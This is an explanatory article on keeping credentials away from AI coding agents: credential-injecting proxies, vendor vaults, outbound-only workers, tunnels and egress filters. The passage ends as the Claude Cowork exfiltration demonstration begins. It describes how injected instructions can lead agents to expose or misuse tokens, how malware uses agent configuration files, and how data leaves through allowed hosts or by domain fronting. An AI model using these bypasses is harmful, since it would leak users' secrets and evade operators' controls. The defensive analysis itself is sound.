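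The next day, GitHub disclosed that attackers had copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after an infected extension compromised an employee's device. GitHub did not name the extension, but Nx's chief executive said Nx was working with GitHub on the effects of the bad release.

On 8 July 2026 npm stopped running installation scripts by default, which would have blocked the original Nx script. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) reports that within a month, a new Shai-Hulud campaign was instead using the configuration files of editors and coding agents to run malicious code when a developer opens the repository or starts an agent session. A new sandbox for each task doesn't remove a configuration file that is part of the repository, because the agent downloads it again with the code.

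Revoking stolen tokens has also become riskier. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October attack whose malware deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen GitHub tokens. Victims therefore have to remove the malware before revoking the tokens, and the attacker can keep using them until then.

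## Docker Sandboxes: letting an agent use a credential it never holds

Much of the damage in the Nx attack came from tokens that still worked after the malware was gone. Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolated environments on the developer's own computer (the host), is designed to keep real tokens out of those environments, where they could be copied. The agent can still open a pull request or call a model, because a proxy on the host adds the real credential after the request leaves the sandbox.

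### One request through the proxy

Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and tries to open a pull request through GitHub's API. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes most of what happens to the API request.

1. **The placeholder.** The developer stores a GitHub token once, normally in the operating system's keychain. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds only a placeholder such as the text "proxy-managed". Any program in the sandbox can read this text, but it is worthless anywhere else.
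2. **The outgoing request.** GitHub's command-line tool writes an HTTPS request to api.github.com and puts the placeholder in the authorization header, the line of a web request that carries a credential. Code in the sandbox can see the whole request at this point.
3. **The match.** The proxy compares the destination with a list of domains for each service. GitHub's list has six. A request to any other address gets no GitHub credential, so a stranger's server would receive the placeholder at most.
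4. **Decryption.** An ordinary proxy can't change a header inside an HTTPS request, because it passes on an encrypted stream that it can't read. Anthropic describes the usual solution in its deployment guide. The operator adds the proxy's own certificate authority to the list of authorities that the sandbox trusts. The proxy can then present its own certificate for api.github.com, decrypt the request, and open a second encrypted connection to the real GitHub. A program in the sandbox can detect this by checking who issued the certificate, but it can't see what the proxy does next.
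5. **The real header.** The proxy looks up the token on the host and overwrites the authorization header with it. Nothing in the sandbox can observe this step.
6. **The reply.** GitHub accepts the token, creates the pull request and replies through the proxy. Code in the sandbox can read the reply, including any private data that the token gave access to.

The proxy adds the GitHub token based on the request's destination, regardless of the value in the sandbox's environment variable. That variable holds a placeholder because some tools refuse to start without a token. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes the same arrangement for agents on Google's Gemini API, where a dummy token gets GitHub's command-line tool past its login check.

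Because only the destination counts, malware like the Nx script could use the token through the proxy too.

For services that Docker doesn't support by default, developers can define custom secrets, which Docker still calls experimental. Each one gets a random placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real secret only if it appears in a chosen header of a request to a chosen host. This is a little stricter, but any program that can read the environment variable can still use the secret.

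By default, every sandbox can use a service credential unless the developer restricts it to one sandbox, so a compromised session on a hobby project could use a token meant for work. Docker can also limit a credential to the installation phase. The proxy then stops adding it before the agent starts, unless another credential for the running session covers the same domain. The proxy doesn't add credentials to plain HTTP requests, which keeps it from sending tokens unencrypted.

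### Vaults at OpenAI and Anthropic

When an agent runs on a provider's servers, the provider needs somewhere to keep the customer's credentials. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer vaults, which are credential stores that a customer attaches to a session. Neither company's API returns a secret once the customer has stored it.

In OpenAI's design, the sandbox receives a placeholder in an environment variable, and a network proxy replaces it with the real secret in HTTPS requests to approved hosts. OpenAI keeps separate lists of the hosts the sandbox may contact and the hosts that may receive the secret, so an agent could read a documentation site without the proxy sending a key there. The second list accepts only exact host names, which avoids the overly broad wildcards that Cursor warns its customers about.

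*Scaling Managed Agents* describes the less safe design that Anthropic at first used for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted service for long-running agents. A single container held the harness, the session's history and the sandbox. Code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose them. An attacker with those credentials could then start new, unrestricted sessions.

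Anthropic considered narrowing what the tokens could do but decided that this wasn't enough by itself. A narrow token is safe only if its designers have guessed correctly what Claude can't do with it, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Instead, Anthropic moved the harness and the credentials out of the container, which also made sessions start faster.

The new design first covered tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy outside the sandbox uses a session token to find the credential in the vault, then calls the service. Even the harness never receives the credential. *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced that Anthropic had extended vaults to command-line tools by putting placeholders in environment variables.

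Pluto Security examined a Managed Agents sandbox from the inside in April 2026. It found a certificate authority for inspecting encrypted traffic, as step 4 requires, and concluded that vault secrets never enter the sandbox, which it considers the platform's strongest security property. The agent can still read a key that a customer puts elsewhere, such as in a system prompt, an ordinary environment variable or a mounted file.

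The three designs differ in details that affect how much a compromised session could do. The Anthropic column follows Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*.

| | Docker | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the secret can go** | Authentication header, or chosen headers for custom secrets | Request header | Headers, body or both; both unless the customer chooses |
| **Which hosts can receive it** | A list for each service; custom secrets may use wildcards | Exact host names only | A list, or any host if the customer allows it |
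| **Does a replaced secret reach a running session?** | Yes, for service credentials | No, it needs a new session | Yes |
| **Which sandboxes the built-in proxy covers** | Sandboxes on the developer's computer; cloud ones need separate setup | OpenAI-hosted only | Anthropic-hosted; customers who host their own need their own proxy |

Replacing a secret quickly matters during an attack. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it with the service that issued it or stop a running session, so a customer who suspects a compromise has to do both separately.

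*Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a private beta opened on 12 November 2026 that also lets customers run the whole Managed Agents service themselves. The customer runs the server, its database and the workers that carry out the agent's commands, while Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network. Previously, customers could host only the sandbox, and Anthropic handled the credentials.

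Self-hosted customers can keep credentials in their own secrets manager. Anthropic promises that the proxy will attach them for MCP tools and "supported API calls", and Pogorelec advises checking whether it does so for any other service before an agent goes live. Customers who host the sandbox also enforce the list of allowed hosts in their own firewall, so they take over some of the configuration that protects their credentials.

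### Can code in the sandbox read the Git token?

Anthropic's published accounts of how Managed Agents handles Git tokens are not quite consistent. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, the service uses each repository's token to clone the repository during sandbox setup, then adds it to the local Git remote, the saved address that Git uses for pulling and pushing. Anthropic says this lets Git work "without the agent ever handling the token itself".

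An agent that never handles a token may still be able to read it. Git normally saves a remote's address in a text file inside the repository, so if the address contained the token, any program in the sandbox could read the file and copy the token. The wording also fits a safer design, in which the saved address points to a proxy that holds the token.

*Managed Agents*, a reference file in a third-party software package, describes the safer design. It says that the token never enters the container and that a Git proxy on Anthropic's side adds it after a request leaves the sandbox, so code in the container can't read it. The file appears to copy material from Anthropic's *Claude API skill*, a set of instructions that Anthropic publishes openly and bundles with Claude Code. Anthropic's official page, *Accessing GitHub*, says that the service uses the token to clone and push, but doesn't say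 whether the sandbox can read it.

A related product makes the proxy explanation more likely. Claude Code on the web runs coding sessions in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how it gives Git in the sandbox a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the request, including which branch it would push to, and then attaches the real GitHub token. It would be odd for Anthropic to build this for one hosted product and leave a readable token in another.

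In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki repeats Anthropic's account of the remote and concludes that code in the sandbox can't reach any credentials, but reports no test of the Git token. Customers could check their own sessions by attaching a test repository with a worthless token and looking at the saved remote.

Until they have done so, it is safest to assume that the token might be readable and to limit it to one repository. The official page lists GitHub's "repo" scope for cloning private repositories, but that scope covers every private repository the user can reach. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to chosen repositories and read-only access. Anthropic lets customers replace a repository's token during a session, which helps if they discover a leak.

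Some sandboxes do store Git credentials where the agent can read them. E2B, which sells sandboxes for agents, has a function that saves a login on the sandbox's disk so that Git needs to authenticate only once. E2B named it "dangerouslyAuthenticate" and warns that any process in the sandbox can read the login.

### What a stolen token is worth

An illustrative calculation shows how much difference it makes to keep the token outside. Suppose a GitHub token is valid for 90 days and malware copies it on the first day. If nobody revokes it, the thief can use it from anywhere for:

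90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 minutes

Now suppose that a proxy holds the token and the attacker takes over a 40-minute session. The attacker can use the token only during those 40 minutes, only from inside the sandbox, and only at the addresses the proxy approves. As a share of the time available to the thief, this is:

40 ÷ 129,600 = 1/3,240

The example uses favorable numbers. A thief who copies the token at a random point in its life has 45 days left on average, which makes the fraction 1/1,620. An attacker may also get more than one session, since malicious instructions in a repository file could take over every session that reads it. Ten such sessions a day for 90 days would give the attacker 36,000 minutes, or about 28% of the token's life.

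Short-lived tokens narrow the gap further. If the token expired after an hour, someone who stole it would have 60 minutes to use it, compared with 40 for an attacker who can only use it through the proxy. Almost all of the proxy's advantage would then come from limiting where and how an attacker can use the token.

A short attack can still do a lot of damage. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, and a script can copy a lot of source code in 40 minutes. The main benefit of keeping the credential out of the sandbox is that the attack has to happen during the session and through the proxy, where a defender can log it, restrict it and stop it by shutting down the sandbox.

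### Credentials that don't fit the pattern

Replacing a placeholder works best when a program sends its secret unchanged in a header. Many credentials work differently.

Some services expect a key in the body of a request rather than in its headers. Anthropic's proxy can replace placeholders in the body, but Anthropic recommends allowing replacement only in headers, because agents often assemble the body from material they are working with. For example, the proxy might be allowed to send a key to a site where the agent also posts public comments. A compromised agent could then put the placeholder in a comment, and the proxy would replace it with the real key, making the key public. An earlier version of Docker's documentation said that its proxy replaced a custom secret's placeholder anywhere in a request, but the current version limits replacement to chosen headers.

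Replacing a placeholder with the real key doesn't work for services that require signed requests, such as Amazon's cloud services. The client uses the secret key to compute a signature over the request, then sends the signature instead of the key. If the client has only a placeholder, the signature is invalid, and the proxy finds no placeholder in the request to replace. OpenAI recommends keeping such a key in the customer's own application and letting the agent call a tool that performs the operation. A proxy could also sign requests itself, but it would need code for each signature scheme.

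Git can use SSH instead of HTTPS, and an SSH login also depends on a signature. Docker connects the sandbox to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. The keys stay on the host, but processes in the sandbox can request signatures, so these processes could log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the network rules allow. The SSH agent can also sign Git commits, so a compromised session could produce malicious commits that carry the developer's valid signature.

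A database such as PostgreSQL has its own protocol, which a web proxy can't parse. PostgreSQL's standard login method makes the client compute a response from the password, so a placeholder fails for the same reason as with Amazon's signatures. The alternatives are a proxy built for that database or, for most tests, a temporary database whose password protects nothing of value.

**Programs that reject or avoid the proxy.** Some programs use certificate pinning, so they accept only particular certificates for a site and refuse the proxy's. Others ignore the settings that direct traffic to the proxy. Anthropic's example is the standard web request function in Node.js, which ignores those settings by default. If the proxy is the only way out of the sandbox, these programs fail. That is safe, but it tempts a developer in a hurry to open a direct connection and put the real key in the sandbox.

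A service might repeat the request's headers in an error message, which would bring the real key into the sandbox. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it checks the reply and masks the secret, including in three common encodings. Docker warns that this can't catch everything. For example, a service could split the key across two fields, and the proxy doesn't inspect messages sent over WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way connections.

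A reply can also contain a new secret. Under OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access, a program may exchange one credential for a temporary token. Anthropic's proxy makes substitutions only in outgoing requests, so the sandbox receives the new token in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle some of these exchanges and give the sandbox a placeholder instead, but an agent's configuration can turn this protection off.

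**Keys that the sandbox has to hold.** A sandbox often needs a credential for the proxy itself. Pluto Security found one in the environment variables of Anthropic's sandbox, where any process could read it. It was valid for four hours and contained the customer's organization ID and the full list of hosts the session could contact, which would show an attacker where data could be sent. When Pluto tried the credential from another container, the proxy refused it. A credential tied to one container is of little use to a thief, but the sandbox doesn't need the list of hosts.

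### Misusing a credential without reading it

The main objection to credential firewalls is that the proxy remains a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. An attacker often needs only to use a credential, for example to delete branches or publish a repository, without ever reading it. Hartman argues in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* that AI agents are especially prone to this problem because text they read can change what they do. Hartman adds that even when each of an agent's credentials is narrow, together they may allow more than anyone intended.

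The objection is right about the risk that remains with the proxy. Pluto Security similarly describes the remaining risk in Managed Agents as the misuse of tools the agent is allowed to use. This risk is a reason to add further limits, but it doesn't justify putting the token back in the sandbox, where an attacker could steal it as well as misuse it. Several such limits are available.

The simplest safeguard is a narrower credential. A token that can write to only one repository can't be used to damage others, and the service enforces this limit even if the proxy fails. But some services don't offer permissions that match the task, and a vault can't always make up for this. According to hi120ki, Anthropic's vault can't make a read-write Slack token read-only, so the customer has to request a narrower token from Slack. For MCP tools, customers can instead restrict which tools the agent may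 call. With the note-taking service Notion, for example, they could allow the agent to read pages, require approval before it creates one, and forbid deletion.

Because the proxy can read the decrypted request, it can also apply rules to what the request does. Web requests have a method, such as GET for reading or DELETE for deleting, and a path that identifies the resource. In an example from NVIDIA, a sandbox's proxy lets the agent read from GitHub's API but blocks its attempt to add a file, and would do so even if the agent had a token with full write access.

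Writing these rules requires some knowledge of each service. Cloning and pushing with Git over HTTPS both use the POST method, so a rule has to distinguish them by path. GitHub's GraphQL interface accepts both reads and writes as POST requests to the same path. A rule based only on method and path can't separate the two, so the proxy has to examine the body or block the interface. The branch check in Claude Code on the web is a more specific rule of this kind, and it fits the bug-fix task well because the agent only needs to push one branch.

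Hartman prefers shorter-lived credentials and has proposed a standard in which an agent asks a broker for a new credential before each action. In one example, an agent reads cloud monitoring data, queries a database, opens a ticket and notifies a colleague. For the first step, it gets a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds. Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the agent at that point can't reach the other three services, because their credentials don't exist yet.

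This works well against someone who copies the token and leaves, but less well against an attacker who stays in control of the agent, because the agent can also ask the broker for the next credential. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, so stopping the attacker depends on whether its policy detects that the request is out of place. Hartman's proposal, still an early draft, includes checks on each agent's usual behavior, but these could make mistakes, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

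The last option is to require approval before the proxy adds a credential. Docker asks the developer to approve which credentials a third-party agent configuration may use and which domains may receive them, then saves the answer. In an unattended run with no saved approval, the sandbox starts without the credential. Requiring approval prevents an unfamiliar configuration from using a GitHub token without the developer's knowledge, but it doesn't check individual requests to approved domains.

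Hartman's broker would let low-risk actions through automatically, hold moderate ones for a person's approval, and require a person to confirm destructive ones with a second login factor. This rule could have stopped the PocketOS deletion if the broker had classified deleting a database as destructive. The paid testers in Anthropic's study became less attentive as requests accumulated, so the approach depends on keeping approvals rare.

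Narrow permissions and request rules are the strongest of these defenses because they work even if nobody notices an attack. Someone who knows the task has to write them, which is easy for an agent that fixes bugs in one repository. If an agent has a different job every hour, its permissions will tend to grow until they cover everything it might need.

### The proxy as a target

A proxy that holds every credential is an attractive target, as the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM showed. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign affected 500,000 corporate identities, and blames the concentration of long-lived keys in one place.

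Keeping credentials in one place is less of a problem for Docker's proxy, which serves one developer and normally takes credentials from an existing keychain. With a company gateway or a provider's vault, a single failure could expose many people's keys. A proxy is still safer than putting keys in every sandbox, because it doesn't run untrusted code. But it does process requests from that code, and a bug in how it handles them could be serious. Anthropic found that its established isolation software was dependable but its own custom proxy failed.

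Docker's proxy can get a credential by running a command on the host, such as one that reads it from a password manager. If the command used a script in the project folder, the agent could edit the script, and the host would run the agent's code with the developer's full access. Docker therefore runs these commands from a new temporary directory and tells developers to keep the scripts where the sandbox can't write.

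Attackers can also abuse a vault without breaking into it. In April 2026, hi120ki found that anyone with API access to a Managed Agents workspace could start a session with any of the workspace's vaults. Bob could attach Alice's vault and read her Notion pages through an agent, even if he had no access to them in Notion. Anthropic's console warned about this sharing. hi120ki recommends giving only administrators access to the console and published a separate interface where users can register only their own credentials.

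Hartman's draft would split the broker into components that are each worth less to an attacker than the whole. One component decides whether to approve a request but holds no credentials. Another issues credentials but acts only on approvals that the first has signed. An attacker who compromises the first component gets no stored keys, though they could approve their own requests until someone notices.

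## Cursor and OpenAI workers: connections that start only from inside

A proxy can keep tokens out of the sandbox, but the sandbox still has to receive the agent's commands. Docker Sandboxes avoids this problem because the agent runs on the developer's own computer. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic also offer agents whose harness runs in the vendor's cloud while the commands run on a customer's machine. That machine is often on a private network, behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

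Companies accept this because some work can't easily move to the vendor. Pertschuk's *Run cloud agents on machines you manage* lists Cursor's reasons: direct access to source control and internal services, special hardware such as GPUs or Macs, and build systems that are hard to package. Cloud agents already create more than 60% of the pull requests that Cursor merges internally.

### Older ways through the firewall

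*Making private MCP servers reachable without making them public* (Kurylenko, 2026) describes three older ways to let a hosted service reach a private one. A company can publish an address for the hosted service to call, but then anyone on the internet can try to connect to it. It can hire a tunnel provider, which adds another vendor to review and trust. Or it can connect the networks with a VPN or a peering link, which usually opens far more of the network than one integration needs.

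Cursor's hosted agents still use links of this kind to reach private code, and Cursor says these links often require inbound firewall rules. Even so, it recommends that most teams, including those that need private network access, try hosted agents before running a fleet of workers.

Build services already used outbound-only connections. GitHub Actions builds and tests code automatically, and customers can run it on their own machines by installing a program called a runner. According to GitHub's *Requirements for self-hosted runner machines*, the runner receives its jobs over outbound HTTPS connections on port 443. The version for companies that host GitHub themselves describes a long poll, in which the runner sends a request, the server holds it open until there is a job or the time runs out, and the runner then sends another. Buildkite's *Network requirements* describes the same outbound-only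 rule for its build agents.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* compares the company's runner for Claude Code to a self-hosted build runner. Their network connections work in much the same way, but a build normally follows steps that someone wrote beforehand, while a model chooses an agent's commands as it goes.

### How a command reaches the machine

To set up a Cursor worker, the customer installs Cursor's command-line tool on a machine with access to the code and starts the worker with one command. The worker opens a long-lived HTTPS connection to Cursor's cloud. Firewalls normally let replies through on a connection that started inside the network, so Cursor can send data to the worker while the connection stays open.

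When a developer starts a task, perhaps from Slack, Cursor assigns it to a suitable worker. The harness calls the model and sends each tool call, such as a request to run the tests, to the worker over the open connection. The worker runs the call and returns the result, which the harness passes to the model. After the session, the worker waits an hour by default for follow-up messages, then exits so that the customer can reset the machine.

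The session itself needs only two hosts, api2.cursor.sh and api2direct.cursor.sh. The worker also contacts downloads.cursor.com for updates and an Amazon storage address to upload screenshots and videos. Cursor says that sessions keep working without access to the last two, so a cautious customer can block the storage address. The task may need other hosts, such as a git server or a package registry.

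OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar design with a stricter separation of keys:

1. The customer's application, which runs outside the sandbox, uses its main API key to create a session. OpenAI returns an environment ID and a connection address.
2. The application passes both into the sandbox, along with a separate environment key.
3. In the sandbox, a program called the executor registers with api.openai.com, using the ID and the environment key.
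4. The executor opens a WebSocket connection to codex-cloud-environments.chatgpt.com. OpenAI's harness sends commands over it, and the executor returns the results.
5. If the connection drops, the executor opens it again.

The executor runs shell commands, reads and writes files, and can use MCP servers inside the sandbox. Each session needs its own executor, but executors in the same environment share that environment's files and credentials. OpenAI therefore tells customers to separate environments by user or workload.

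### A key that the agent can read

The executor has to authenticate, so it needs a key inside the sandbox, where code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI acknowledges this and limits what the key can do. The customer gives the key permission to connect environments and sets every other permission to "None". The main key, which can start sessions and pay for model use, never enters the sandbox.

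The restriction works only if the customer follows the instructions, because someone could put the main key in the sandbox instead. A thief who had the environment key and a session's environment ID might also be able to connect another machine in place of the real one, receive the agent's commands and send back false results. The environment key must belong to the same user or service account as the session, which limits the attack to one owner's sessions. A company that runs every session under one service account loses most of that protection.

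Other vendors' workers hold keys that can do more:

| System | Key on the machine | What the key allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's executor | Environment key | Connecting environments |
| Cursor's pool worker | Service account key | Starting workers, listing and claiming waiting tasks, adding and removing pools |
| Claude Managed Agents worker | Environment key | Taking work from one environment's queue and submitting results |
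| Claude Code runner that stays on | Environment secret | Registering runners and taking any session waiting for that environment |
| Claude Code runner started on demand | Single-use work order | Registering one runner, once |

Cursor's built-in controller, the program that starts workers as tasks arrive, passes its own key to each worker in an environment variable. If a compromised session could read that variable, it could probably claim another developer's waiting task and assign it to an attacker's machine. Cursor also has keys limited to one repository, and using one would reduce the damage.

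The last Anthropic arrangement in the table is the safest because it keeps the reusable secret on a separate machine that never runs users' code. For runners that stay on, Anthropic tells customers to assume that every session can read the environment secret, and to replace that secret after any suspected compromise. In Managed Agents, each piece of work can also carry a secret for that session alone, according to Anthropic's *Security model*.

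OpenAI assumes that an attacker will copy the key, so it makes the copy nearly useless. Anthropic's work order goes further because it can be used only once.

### What leaves the network

When Cursor launched its self-hosted agents, Bazzi wrote in *Run cloud agents in your own infrastructure* that the codebase would "never leave" the customer's environment. The repository as a whole does stay there, but a model in the vendor's cloud has to receive the code it works on.

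Cursor's later descriptions are more careful. Its documentation lists two things that leave the network: the parts of files that the model reads, and output such as screenshots. Pertschuk adds that command results also go to Cursor and may contain code, and that Cursor may store session transcripts.

The other vendors' self-hosted agents also run on the customer's machines but send session transcripts to the vendor. Anthropic stores the transcript of a self-hosted Claude Code session, including tool results, so that the user can resume the session on another device. Warp keeps repositories on the customer's machines but sends transcripts with file contents and command output through its own servers.

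The full copy of the repository, the build caches and any files that the agent doesn't read stay with the customer. Stored credentials also stay there unless a command prints them. If a failing test prints its environment variables, any key among them goes to the vendor with the rest of the output and may end up in a stored transcript. An outbound-only connection can't prevent this, but a credential firewall can, because the test would print only placeholders.

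### Tunnels to internal tools and databases

Sometimes an agent only needs to query one internal database and doesn't need to run commands on a machine inside the network. For these cases, Anthropic and OpenAI offer tunnels that give their clouds access to MCP servers on a private network. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, an agent can use a tunnel whether it runs in Anthropic's cloud or on the customer's machine.

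Anthropic's tunnel consists of two programs on the customer's network. The first, Cloudflare's open-source connector, opens outbound connections to Cloudflare's servers. When Claude looks something up in the database, Anthropic sends the request back over one of those connections. The second program, a proxy supplied by Anthropic, decrypts the request, checks that its destination is in a range the customer has approved, and forwards it to the right MCP server. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* warns that "outbound-only" describes the connection, but the requests carried over it travel inwards.

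Cloudflare carries the traffic but can't read it, because a second layer of encryption runs from Anthropic to the customer's proxy. According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, Cloudflare still learns the customer's outgoing internet address and the timing and volume of the traffic. An attacker who stole both the tunnel's token and its private encryption key could impersonate the proxy and read the requests.

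OpenAI's tunnel doesn't use a third party. A small client on the customer's network collects waiting requests from OpenAI by long polling, passes them to the MCP server and returns the responses. The client is open source, so customers can check what it connects to. Kurylenko presents not needing another vendor as an advantage, but is describing OpenAI's own product. Anthropic's second layer of encryption also addresses most of the concern about Cloudflare reading the data.

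Either tunnel can expose much less than a worker does. A worker accepts shell commands, whereas a tunnel passes requests to particular tools, and a customer could offer a tool that only reads one database. OpenAI also lets customers put ordinary web APIs behind its tunnel. The customer labels each approved API and sets its allowed methods and maximum response size. OpenAI's side can then call these APIs only by label and can't choose an address itself.

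### Attacks on exposed machines

Outbound-only connections hide a worker from port scans, and the company doesn't need to make an exception in its firewall. Bugs in the worker are also harder to exploit, because strangers can't connect to it.

OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant, shows what can happen when an agent accepts connections from the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies reachable from the internet and judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reports that the count soon passed 135,000.

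These figures count exposed services, not successful attacks, although SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the first group to earlier breaches. A properly configured firewall would also have protected these services, but the outbound-only design works without an open port, so nobody has to secure one.

Customers can still open a port by accident. Cursor's worker has an optional monitoring server that reports whether the worker is healthy and whether it is busy, and one of Cursor's examples sets this server to listen on all of the machine's network addresses. The server isn't meant to accept commands, but outsiders have no reason to see it, so the firewall should still refuse inbound connections even when every worker is outbound-only.

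### Data theft from inside the network

The outbound-only rule doesn't stop a compromised session from sending data out. The session is also behind the firewall and may be able to reach other internal machines, since access to internal services is a common reason for using a worker. Kurylenko's objection to VPNs, that they open too much of the network, applies equally to a worker that can reach every server in the company.

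For Claude Code runners, Anthropic recommends a separate part of the network where sessions can contact only Anthropic's required hosts, the git host and the internal services they need. The customer has to enforce this, because Anthropic can't check it. Approval requests can't replace this restriction, because by default these runners allow shell commands without asking.

A list of allowed hosts can still be too broad, as with the wildcard for Cursor's storage address. GitHub's runners need a similar wildcard for Microsoft's cloud storage so they can upload logs and build output.

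Rules at the edge of a network segment can also fail to block the local address where a cloud machine gets credentials for its identity, because requests to that address never cross the edge. Anthropic tells customers to block the address inside the container and to give the machine's identity as few permissions as possible.

### Commands from a hijacked account or vendor

A worker carries out the tool calls that arrive over its connection. These calls look the same whether they come from a developer's task, someone who has stolen the developer's login, or an intruder in the vendor's systems.

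Attackers have already used build runners this way. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reports that the Shai-Hulud worm registered infected machines as GitHub runners in November 2025, which let attackers send them commands. The traffic all went to github.com, so ordinary network defences largely could not detect it, according to the security company Sysdig.

A stolen account is probably the more likely way into a coding agent's worker, because so many people can start a session. Anthropic says that any member of an organization can send a Claude Code session to any of the organization's self-hosted environments. If an administrator also connects Slack channels, everyone in the Slack workspace gets access by default, even people without a Claude account. Bazzi quotes a manager at the financial company Money Forward who was preparing to let nearly 1,000 engineers create pull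 requests from Slack through Cursor's self-hosted agents. One stolen login could be enough for an attacker to run commands inside the company's network.

Cursor lets only a GitHub repository's owners and collaborators send tasks to a self-hosted worker by commenting. Requests from other commenters run on Cursor's machines, or not at all if the customer requires self-hosting. Cursor can also give a worker a short-lived GitHub token for the user who started the task, so that a hijacked account doesn't get access to the whole team's repositories.

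Anthropic offers no access control for individual environments. It advises customers to keep data and credentials on a machine only if everyone who can start a session there is allowed to see them.

Administrators' accounts need more protection than ordinary ones. Cursor's enterprise customers can use its web dashboard to set up hooks, which are commands that workers run at certain points in a session. Someone who took over an administrator's account could probably use a hook to run a command on every worker. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends single sign-on for administrators who manage tunnels, so that the customer's own login rules apply to them.

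None of these account controls would stop an intruder who had taken over the vendor's control service, because the vendor enforces them. The approvals and classifiers in the harness would be equally unreliable. The customer would have to depend on limits it enforces itself, such as egress rules, narrow credentials and a new container for each session.

For tunnels, Anthropic recommends that every MCP server require its own OAuth login. This stops someone who can send requests through the tunnel but has no valid login. It gives less protection against an intruder who also controls the vault where Anthropic keeps the customer's OAuth tokens. A read-only tool would at least prevent that intruder from changing or deleting anything.

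Customers can cut the connection themselves by stopping the worker or blocking the vendor's hosts. In Managed Agents, they can also revoke the environment key, which Anthropic says takes effect on the worker's next request. Someone has to notice the attack first, so it helps to keep a log of commands on the customer's side, where an intruder at the vendor can't edit it. Customers may need to destroy the container rather than just stop the session, because Claude Code's runner doesn't end processes that a command has left running in the background.

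Companies in Anthropic's private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents run the server themselves, so they depend less on the vendor's control service, but Claude still chooses the commands.

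## The Claude Cowork file leak: what a list of allowed destinations misses

A compromised session on an outbound-only worker can still send files out. Egress control is meant to stop this, but in January 2026 PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how files could leave Anthropic's Claude Cowork while its egress control worked as intended. Cowork is an agent for office work, but like many coding agents, it writes and runs code in a sandbox that can reach only a short list of allowed hosts.

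### How egress control works

Egress control starts by blocking all outgoing traffic from the sandbox. The operator then runs a proxy outside the sandbox as the only way out and gives it a list of the hosts the task needs. When a program in the sandbox requests a connection to a host, the proxy allows it only if the host is on the list.

Many tools use a proxy if an environment variable is set, but malicious code can ignore the variable, so the operator also has to close every other route. On Linux, for example, Anthropic says Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network with no connection to the real one. Rules work only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces them, a principle that *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) takes from Ethane, an earlier design for managing networks.

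A developer can build this at home. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes running agents in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, with an off-the-shelf proxy on the host. Firewall rules inside the VM drop almost all traffic that isn't addressed to the proxy. One exception is name lookups, which turn a host name into an IP address. The developer planned to restrict these because they can also carry data out.

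### What a filter can see

The crudest filters check only the IP address. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for checking coding agents' actions, points out that these filters can't distinguish installing a package from sending secrets to an attacker, because both are connections to some address on port 443. Services also change their addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) considers such rules insufficient and calls for rules based on names. The INNOQ developer rejected approving addresses by hand, partly because it was impossible to tell which sites they belonged to. Even so, Anthropic's template for running Claude Code in a development container filters by address, according to Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*.

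A proxy can check host names instead, because a program has to name the host when it asks for a connection. Claude Code's built-in proxy does this and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might name an allowed host and then reach a different one behind it, which is called domain fronting. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox with a stricter proxy. It requires the name at the start of the encrypted connection to match the name the program asked for, and it refuses names that resolve to private addresses.

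To see more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, as Docker's does when it adds a credential. It can then check the method, path, headers and body of each request. This takes extra setup, because programs keep their lists of trusted certificates in different places and each list needs the proxy's certificate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes installing the certificate in the system's list and in those of separate programming languages, then configuring the common package managers to use it. The INNOQ developer decided against decryption to avoid this work.

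| What the filter checks | What it can tell apart | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **IP address** | One server from another | Different sites that share a server |
| **Host name** | An approved site from an unknown one | Different accounts, repositories or functions on the same site |
| **Full request** | Reading from writing, one path from another, one account's key from another's | Harmless content from disguised secrets |

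### An upload to an approved address

Johann Rehberger found the weakness before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Claude's chat product could run code with network access, and how the default setting, "Package managers only", also allowed connections to api.anthropic.com. Rehberger reported in October 2025 that this let an attacker steal data. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that closing it had been a mistake.

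Cowork launched with the same opening, and PromptArmor published its demonstration two days later:

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate files.
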